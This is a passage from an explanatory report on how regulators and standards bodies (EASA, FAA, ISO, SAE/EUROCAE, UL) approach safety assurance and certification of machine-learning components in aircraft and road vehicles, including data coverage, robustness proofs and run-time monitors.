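The comparison shows that some failures to prove stability come from the method. At one shade, polytopes proved at least 83 images stable that zonotopes could not. At two shades, 1,155 images remained unproved even with polytopes. The team asked whether this was due to a limitation of the method or a weakness in the network, and planned to search for counterexamples. Until the cause is known, the result cannot support a claim that the network is stable or unstable on those images.

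The objective about stable training, LM-11, has the least research behind it. The MLEAP Consortium considered a test easy to set up but rated the risk of failing to meet the objective as high. In one test, the team retrained the damage detector after removing part of its training data. Accuracy for one class of dent stayed steady until three-quarters of the data had been removed. For another class, it stayed at about 0.1 until 55% had been removed, then rose suddenly. A detector can be stable in this sense and still perform poorly, so a stability result is useful only alongside evidence of good performance.

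### What reached the proposed rules

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a general framework covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. The framework applies to supervised learning and to unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples.

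Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal's requirements are independent of the technology. This means EASA does not have to amend its rules whenever researchers invent a better test. But a rule can then require representative data without specifying how to show that data are representative, so applicants need a separate means of compliance for that.

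In June 2026, EASA proposed issue 3 of its concept paper, which further extends its guidance to cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The consultation closed on 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters, explains that because a network's output is difficult to trace to a requirement, EASA has the applicant describe the operational domain precisely and show that the model is working inside it. This is a reasonable substitute, but it makes the whole argument depend more on evidence that the data cover the domain.

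That evidence is still hard to produce. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA wants evidence that the operational domain has no safety gaps. The paper suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking the data in each. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so ten intervals per input would make 100,000 boxes, and engineers could check them all. A camera scene described by 20 factors, each also split into ten intervals, would have 10²⁰ boxes, so a trillion images could reach at most one box in 100 million.

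Numerical guarantees of generalisation also remain an objective, but there is no agreed method of producing them for deep networks. MLEAP found the bounds for such networks inconclusive in 2024, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still lists quantifiable bounds among EASA's demands. MLEAP suggested adding statistical tests, simulation and conformal prediction, which gives a set of answers likely to include the right one, so EASA's requirement does not have to rest on one formula. These methods need representative data too.

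In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) recommends asking how a company selected and labelled its data, whether its tests cover abnormal conditions and how the evidence relates to the safety assessment. Asking these questions would expose many of the gaps in published safety cases, although regulators could still disagree about which answers are good enough.

### The delayed industry standard

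The SAE and EUROCAE committee is drafting a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that could supply some of the missing answers. The draft follows the W shape and treats the model and its data processing as a single component. The first issue will cover only supervised models that do not change after deployment, and only functions up to level C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, where failures have the worst effects.

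The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from August to mid-September. At that time the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Two separate documents, one on reinforcement learning that includes a gap analysis and one on use cases, are due in June 2027. The committee had planned to publish the use cases document in the second quarter of 2026.

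The delay matters because EASA had wanted the standard in time to support its rulemaking. The standard's scope also differs from EASA's. EASA's first proposal includes unsupervised learning and its latest concept paper covers reinforcement learning, but the first issue of the standard will cover neither. A company using these techniques would have to meet objectives without an industry standard for how to do so.

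Bezzecchi and colleagues also report the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) concern that the draft emphasises the development process more than the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics, such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes and completeness of the data, and then show that the deployed system meets them. This concern is similar to Kläs and colleagues' complaint that a list of good practices does not show that a system is safe. But the FAA's approach needs a way to measure the data's completeness, which MLEAP did not find.

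### The American route

The FAA has started with individual applications instead of general rules. In one, Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot makes the decision, and the function is at level D. Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its operational domain, its data and training, and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle new certification questions.

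This is the strongest evidence in Bezzecchi and colleagues' account that existing processes can accommodate a neural network, though one co-author works for Collins. It is much weaker evidence that they could accommodate a camera system that warns of other aircraft. The altitude network is small and advisory, and the company chose it partly because little could go wrong.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a broader US review of methods, is the final report of a project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024. It evaluates verification and validation methods and considers run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the system and can hand control to a safer alternative. It recommends new standards and certification processes for AI, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. The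 report appeared in June 2026, but the project ended more than a year before EASA published its proposed rules.

Run-time assurance is attractive because a simple monitor may be easier to verify than a large network. But a monitor on an aircraft could reject correct outputs, as SMIRK's anomaly detector did.

### Documented influence and resemblance

Similar ideas appear throughout these documents, but similarity does not show that one group borrowed from another. Engineers who try to certify a neural network will soon worry about its training data, whether or not they have read a survey. Several links do have direct evidence:

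| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| First EASA and Daedalean study to MLEAP | MLEAP updated the study's table of generalisation bounds |
| MLEAP to concept paper issue 2 | EASA states that it used preliminary results from MLEAP's interim report |
| EASA's 2023 AI roadmap to its guidance and rulemaking | EASA describes the roadmap, its action plan for AI, as the basis for both |
| Statement of concerns to ED-324 | The same committee wrote the statement to prepare for the standard |
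| AMLAS to ED-324 | Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the draft takes account of AMLAS |

Because the roadmap is a general plan, it does not show how much of issue 2 reached the proposed rules.

Paterson and colleagues credited Ashmore and colleagues' survey as the initial basis for AMLAS, which the committee then considered when it developed ED-324, a draft aviation standard. The committee's use of AMLAS does not show which provisions of ED-324, if any, came from the survey. The committee also considered UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, and a French white paper on certifying machine learning.

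There is no such evidence for other similarities. MLEAP's definition of a complete data set is close to Ashmore and colleagues' idea of completeness over the operational domain, but both could have come from ordinary testing practice. The FAA's first example is at level D, the level at which Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel had argued in 2022 that a neural network could comply with existing rules. The FAA prefers to start with less critical functions, so it would probably have chosen such an example without their paper.

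The dates also limit what MLEAP can have influenced. Its interim report appeared in May 2023, in time for issue 2 of the concept paper in March 2024, but the final report, with the full results on generalisation bounds, came two months after issue 2. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's presentation on the later rulemaking phase, still includes MLEAP among the contributions to EASA's guidance, so EASA may have used the final results since then. For now, EASA handles early applications case by case, using the concept paper's objectives, and a company with a deep network has to negotiate what will count as a sufficient guarantee.

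## How surveys have been used in standards for road vehicles and other sectors

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, usually called ISO/PAS 8800. It gives carmakers an industry document on the safety of learned components, which aviation is still waiting for. ISO can publish a PAS (Publicly Available Specification) faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions such as a failed chip, and ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies, as when a pedestrian detector runs exactly as its developers intended and still misses someone in dark clothes.

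ISO says in the introduction that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for making the remaining risk acceptably low, because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. The specification instead sets out principles that help each project make its own safety argument. ISO does not cite missing methods as a reason, but if researchers had found proven methods for the gaps reported in the surveys, ISO could at least have required them for common tasks such as detecting pedestrians.

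### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

The life cycle builds on the V-shaped process. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers start the safety argument and define the AI system's safety requirements before working on data and training. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes the argument as an activity that spans the system's whole life.

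Richard Hawkins of the University of York, the lead author of AMLAS, wrote a guide to the specification for BSI, the British standards body. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, sets out what engineers must do in each phase up to validation:

- **Requirements.** They trace each safety requirement for the AI system to a requirement from the vehicle, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure. They also tell the vehicle's engineers about any inputs for which the system falls short.
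- **Design.** They justify their choice of AI technology and argue that their protective measures work.
- **Data.** They identify the properties of the data that matter for safety, analyse how shortcomings could break a safety requirement, and decide how to prevent or reduce them.
- **Verification and validation.** They give every test a pass or fail criterion, test components alone and together, and seek evidence that the system does nothing unintended. Then they check the system inside the vehicle.

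After release, ISO expects companies to collect data from the road, re-evaluate the argument periodically, and revalidate and reapprove retrained models. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that AMLAS concentrates on assurance during development, so it is weaker at this stage.

The specification also describes safety-related properties of AI systems, which engineers can use to build claims, and gives an example of how to structure the argument. One section discusses when to rely on numerical targets and when to rely on qualitative reasoning.

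Some of the required techniques are hard to apply to images. Engineers must derive test cases with suitable methods from ISO 26262, such as grouping inputs that should produce the same behaviour and testing examples from each group. This is easy for speeds and distances but not for photographs, because nobody knows in advance which differences matter to the network.

ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't replace the older standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates a battery's state of charge, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and its model. Engineers first have to decide where ISO 26262 applies unchanged and where they need to adapt it.

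*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes the most serious criticism, which is that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Nobody has done this for level 3 systems, which drive the car but may ask the driver to take over. The specification leaves hazard and risk analysis to other standards, so a team could follow it closely and still start from error limits as poorly justified as those in the SMIRK case.

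### A stop-sign detector trained in Germany

Hawkins's guide applies the specification to a network that detects stop signs, with much the same performance requirements as the AMLAS example described earlier. The car is intended for UK roads, but the data consists of roughly 52,000 images from Germany, showing 43 classes of sign.

| Data requirement | How the example meets it | What is still open |
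|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | The cameras differ but perform similarly and have the same resolution | Whether both cameras sit in a similar position |
| Images show only signs found on UK roads | The team removes signs that the UK does not use | UK signs that Germany does not use are still missing |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | The team trains its labellers and checks random samples | How many labels are wrong |
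| Every UK sign has the same number of images | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and drops surplus speed-limit signs | Each wildlife sign is still rare |
| The data cover every viable combination of six features | The team adds artificial fog, glare and rain | Whether the artificial images are realistic enough |

The last requirement is very demanding because there are so many combinations of conditions. Rain, fog and glare each have four levels, and ambient light, obscuration and damage each have three, which makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. For 43 classes of sign, that would be 74,304 combinations, more than the number of images. The requirement covers only viable combinations, but the team would still have very few photographs of most of them. Artificial images can fill the gaps, but the argument then depends on whether generated rain affects the network as real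 rain does. The example relies on random checks for this.

Hawkins wants to show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. In tests using the DeepCert method, the chosen model keeps a mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze density of 0.5. This result supports a limit on the fog in which the car may operate, but it does not show that the network matches a human driver, because the example gives no figure for human drivers.

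The guide is an illustration, not a real safety case, and Hawkins notes that it covers one iteration of a process that would normally repeat many times. In a real project, an assessor would have to judge, without a pass mark from the specification, whether these answers were good enough.

### How much came from the surveys

ISO/PAS 8800 covers nearly everything the earlier surveys covered, and it adds the argument that the surveys mostly left to others.

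| Subject | Earlier surveys | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A phase in Schwalbe and Schels's survey | Requirements that engineers derive from those of the vehicle |
| Data | A stage in Ashmore and colleagues' survey, with four required properties | A life cycle and safety analysis for data sets |
| Design and training | Methods sorted by phase or by property | Measures for the system's architecture and its development |
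| Verification and validation | Methods sorted by phase or by property | Virtual and physical tests, of components and of the whole AI system |
| Operation | Ashmore and colleagues' deployment stage | Data from the road, retraining and reapproval |
| Development tools | A few methods, such as checks on data-handling software | Reasons to trust AI frameworks and other tools |
| Safety argument | Mostly left to the reader | Required, with an example structure |

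These similarities do not show that ISO borrowed from the surveys. ISO names other standards as the sources of some of its content. It says the safety-related properties are a subset of those in ISO/IEC 22989, a general standard on AI terms. It also builds on parts of ISO 21448 and on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a cross-sector report described below.

The best evidence of a link to a survey is in the British guide. Hawkins sits on the BSI committee that mirrors the ISO subcommittee responsible for ISO/PAS 8800. The guide uses the four data properties from Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson's survey, and it applies DeepCert, which Calinescu and Paterson co-wrote. The survey's ideas have therefore reached official guidance on the specification, but it is only a guess that they also shaped the specification itself.

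Two other resemblances are equally uncertain signs of influence. An annex analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, as Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki had done in 2017. ISO also proposes a causal model of functional insufficiencies, two years after Burton published a causal model of safety assurance. In both cases, committee members could have reached the same idea by working on the same problem.

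Germany's KI Absicherung project is another plausible route to ISO's committee. From 2019 to 2022, carmakers, suppliers and research institutes worked on a safety argument for networks that detect pedestrians, hoping to agree on an industry-wide strategy. Participants also surveyed practical safety methods. Some of the engineers may have brought these ideas to the committee, but this too is a guess, because ISO's introduction mentions no research project.

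Surveys can also examine the standards themselves. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) concluded that automotive standards lagged behind general AI standards on data and the life cycle. The survey appeared on 15 November 2024, weeks before ISO/PAS 8800, which covers both subjects at length. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) has since built on the data guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 with a framework that covers datasets from collection and labelling to maintenance.

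Ullrich and colleagues also concluded that the methods in use could not deal with the difficulties inherent in AI systems, and this conclusion has held up better. They did not expect formal safety proofs for complex AI systems at that stage. They also warned that fine-tuning a general-purpose model invalidates earlier evidence about it. Companies following ISO/PAS 8800 are expected to plan for revalidation, but the document does not make it any easier.

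### Sorting AI by whether existing methods apply

A cross-sector committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has studied the same problem in other industries. Its report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, distinguishes three ways AI can matter for safety. AI can carry out a safety function, it can control equipment that a conventional safety function protects, or engineers can use it to develop a safety function.

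TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I.** Existing functional safety standards are enough.
- **Class II.** Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up the difference.
- **Class III.** Engineers cannot identify adequate methods.

A small decision tree that a reviewer can read might belong in Class I. A pedestrian detector belongs in Class II if adequate methods exist for it and in Class III if they don't, which is the question the surveys were meant to answer. A company has an interest in choosing Class II, but to justify that choice it would have to show that its additional methods establish the claims it needs, not just that researchers have published many such methods.

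The 2023 ISO/IEC draft lists familiar obstacles to verification, including the lack of a specification, limited test coverage and drift over time. One annex examines which software techniques in IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, still apply to AI.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts several ideas from TR 5469 to cars, including its treatment of safety properties, virtual and physical testing, and redundancy, but it does not explicitly use TR 5469's three classes. ISO states that it adapted these ideas, which makes this one of the few clear cases of influence in this field.

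TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs engineers without setting requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to set them. BSI says the new project began because existing cross-sector safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes the technology hard for industries to adopt. The requirements are in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which the committee registered in May 2024. The examples are in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

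In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) recommend using the car specification as an interim solution for aerospace, rail and nuclear power, because relatively little of it is specific to cars. The principles probably transfer, but ISO/PAS 8800 takes its hazard analysis from other automotive standards, so a railway or nuclear plant would have to use its own sector's standards for that part.

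### A list of topics and a catalogue of tests

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, was first published in 2020. It requires a safety case and lists the topics that the case must address, with many prompts about hazards and mistakes that a team might overlook. Philip Koopman, who had written with Wagner about the difficulty of testing autonomous vehicles, led the drafting. His involvement is a documented link between early research on these problems and the standard, but it does not show that a survey supplied the list of topics.

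UL 4600 works rather like a survey with fixed categories, because it makes missing topics visible. It does not prescribe test methods or a pass mark for a pedestrian detector. A team can therefore answer the prompt about training data with weak evidence, which an independent assessor then has to identify.

Work on testing reached a standards body more directly. Grossmann, Wiesbrock and Motta (2021) compiled a catalogue in *Testing ML-based Systems* for KI-LOK, a German project on AI in railways. The testing committee of ETSI, a European standards organisation, received it as a contribution in 2022. The submission does not show which parts ETSI adopted.

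The catalogue describes 11 kinds of testing and review. They include combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of conditions, and metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, if an image shifts by one pixel, the network should still find the same person. Engineers can run a metamorphic test like this without labelling the changed image.

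Grossmann and colleagues also insist on separating development from independent testing, a distinction that ordinary machine learning practice can blur. They regard validation and test data, which developers use to build a good model, as part of development. They say an independent team should then test the whole system, including the software that prepares the network's inputs and interprets its outputs. They acknowledge that engineers can only choose examples by a "best guess", since nobody knows the true distribution of situations on a railway line or a road.

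### New standards and postponed duties

ISO now lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. In February 2026, ISO's *New work items* (2026) included a proposal for a new two-part specification. On 7 October, ISO instead registered two parts of a full international standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology and leave detailed requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning, to later parts. A team building a pedestrian detector may therefore have to wait some time for the requirements it most needs.

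ISO has moved faster on simulation. *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (Highways News, November 2026) reports on a new standard that gives developers and regulators a common way to show that virtual test results are trustworthy. Ashmore and colleagues had already listed the accuracy of complex simulators as an open challenge. A common procedure helps, but each company still has to produce the evidence for its own simulator.

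The EU's AI Act adds legal duties for high-risk AI. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing the supporting standards. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the duties it covers. The Act largely leaves cars to vehicle-approval law, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it updates that law.

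The Act requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. These requirements closely resemble the four data properties in Ashmore and colleagues' survey, which appeared about two years before the European Commission proposed the Act. But these are common ways to describe good data, so a direct link is again a guess. The standards will also have to address how to show that data are complete, which the survey left open.

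### When no method is proven

Standards writers can respond to a gap by banning the use, requiring an argument, prescribing the best available methods, or adding protection around the component.

IEC 61508 comes close to banning AI for fault correction, marking it as not recommended at the upper three of its four safety levels. The draft aviation standard has a similar effect because it offers no guidance for the two most critical levels. A ban is easy to enforce, and standards writers can lift it when they have evidence, but until then the benefits of the banned system are lost. No conventional program recognises pedestrians in camera images nearly as well as a neural network, so a ban could keep out braking systems that would save lives despite their mistakes.

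ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 require a company to argue that its system is safe, rather than prescribing particular tests. This puts the burden on the company, which knows its own system best, and the standards don't become obsolete whenever researchers invent a better test. However, the approach depends heavily on the assessor, who may be the only outsider able to notice a mistake like the loosened limit in SMIRK's results.

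Prescribed methods and limits would make assessments easier to compare, and China is moving towards them. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports a mandatory national standard, and Chinese and American experts are jointly leading a new international project on AI safety in cars. Existing international standards on the subject offer only general principles and guidelines, according to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026). Li Bo of China's automotive standards institute wants the new international standard to turn such principles into numerical indicators, starting with a limit of one incident per 10,000 hours of operation. Engineers would divide this limit among the AI subsystems.

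A company could test that target. About 30,000 hours of driving without an incident would support it with 95% confidence, and 100 cars driving ten hours a day would cover that in a month. If engineers divided the target equally among ten subsystems, each would need about 300,000 hours, or ten months with the same fleet. The driving would have to represent ordinary traffic, and retraining could mean starting the test again. The hours needed also depend on what counts as an incident, because the limit on dangerous failures in the most critical systems is far stricter.

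Prescribing a method is riskier than prescribing a target, because the method may turn out to measure the wrong thing. If a standard had required high neuron coverage soon after researchers proposed it in 2017, carmakers might still be paying to meet a coverage score that has little to do with how many faults their tests find.

The fourth option is to assume that the network will make mistakes and add a supervision function, described in TR 5469, that keeps the system within safe limits. This works well for a factory robot, because a conventional light barrier can stop the arm whenever someone comes near, regardless of the network's output. Stopping is less clearly safe for a car in traffic. A radar could make the car brake for any object ahead, including traffic cones, so SMIRK used a network to confirm that the object was a person.

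A lower speed limit is a simpler form of protection. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only about 4 metres from 30 km/h. The network would still have to detect the pedestrian, but it could do so from closer range, so the safety case would need weaker claims about the network.
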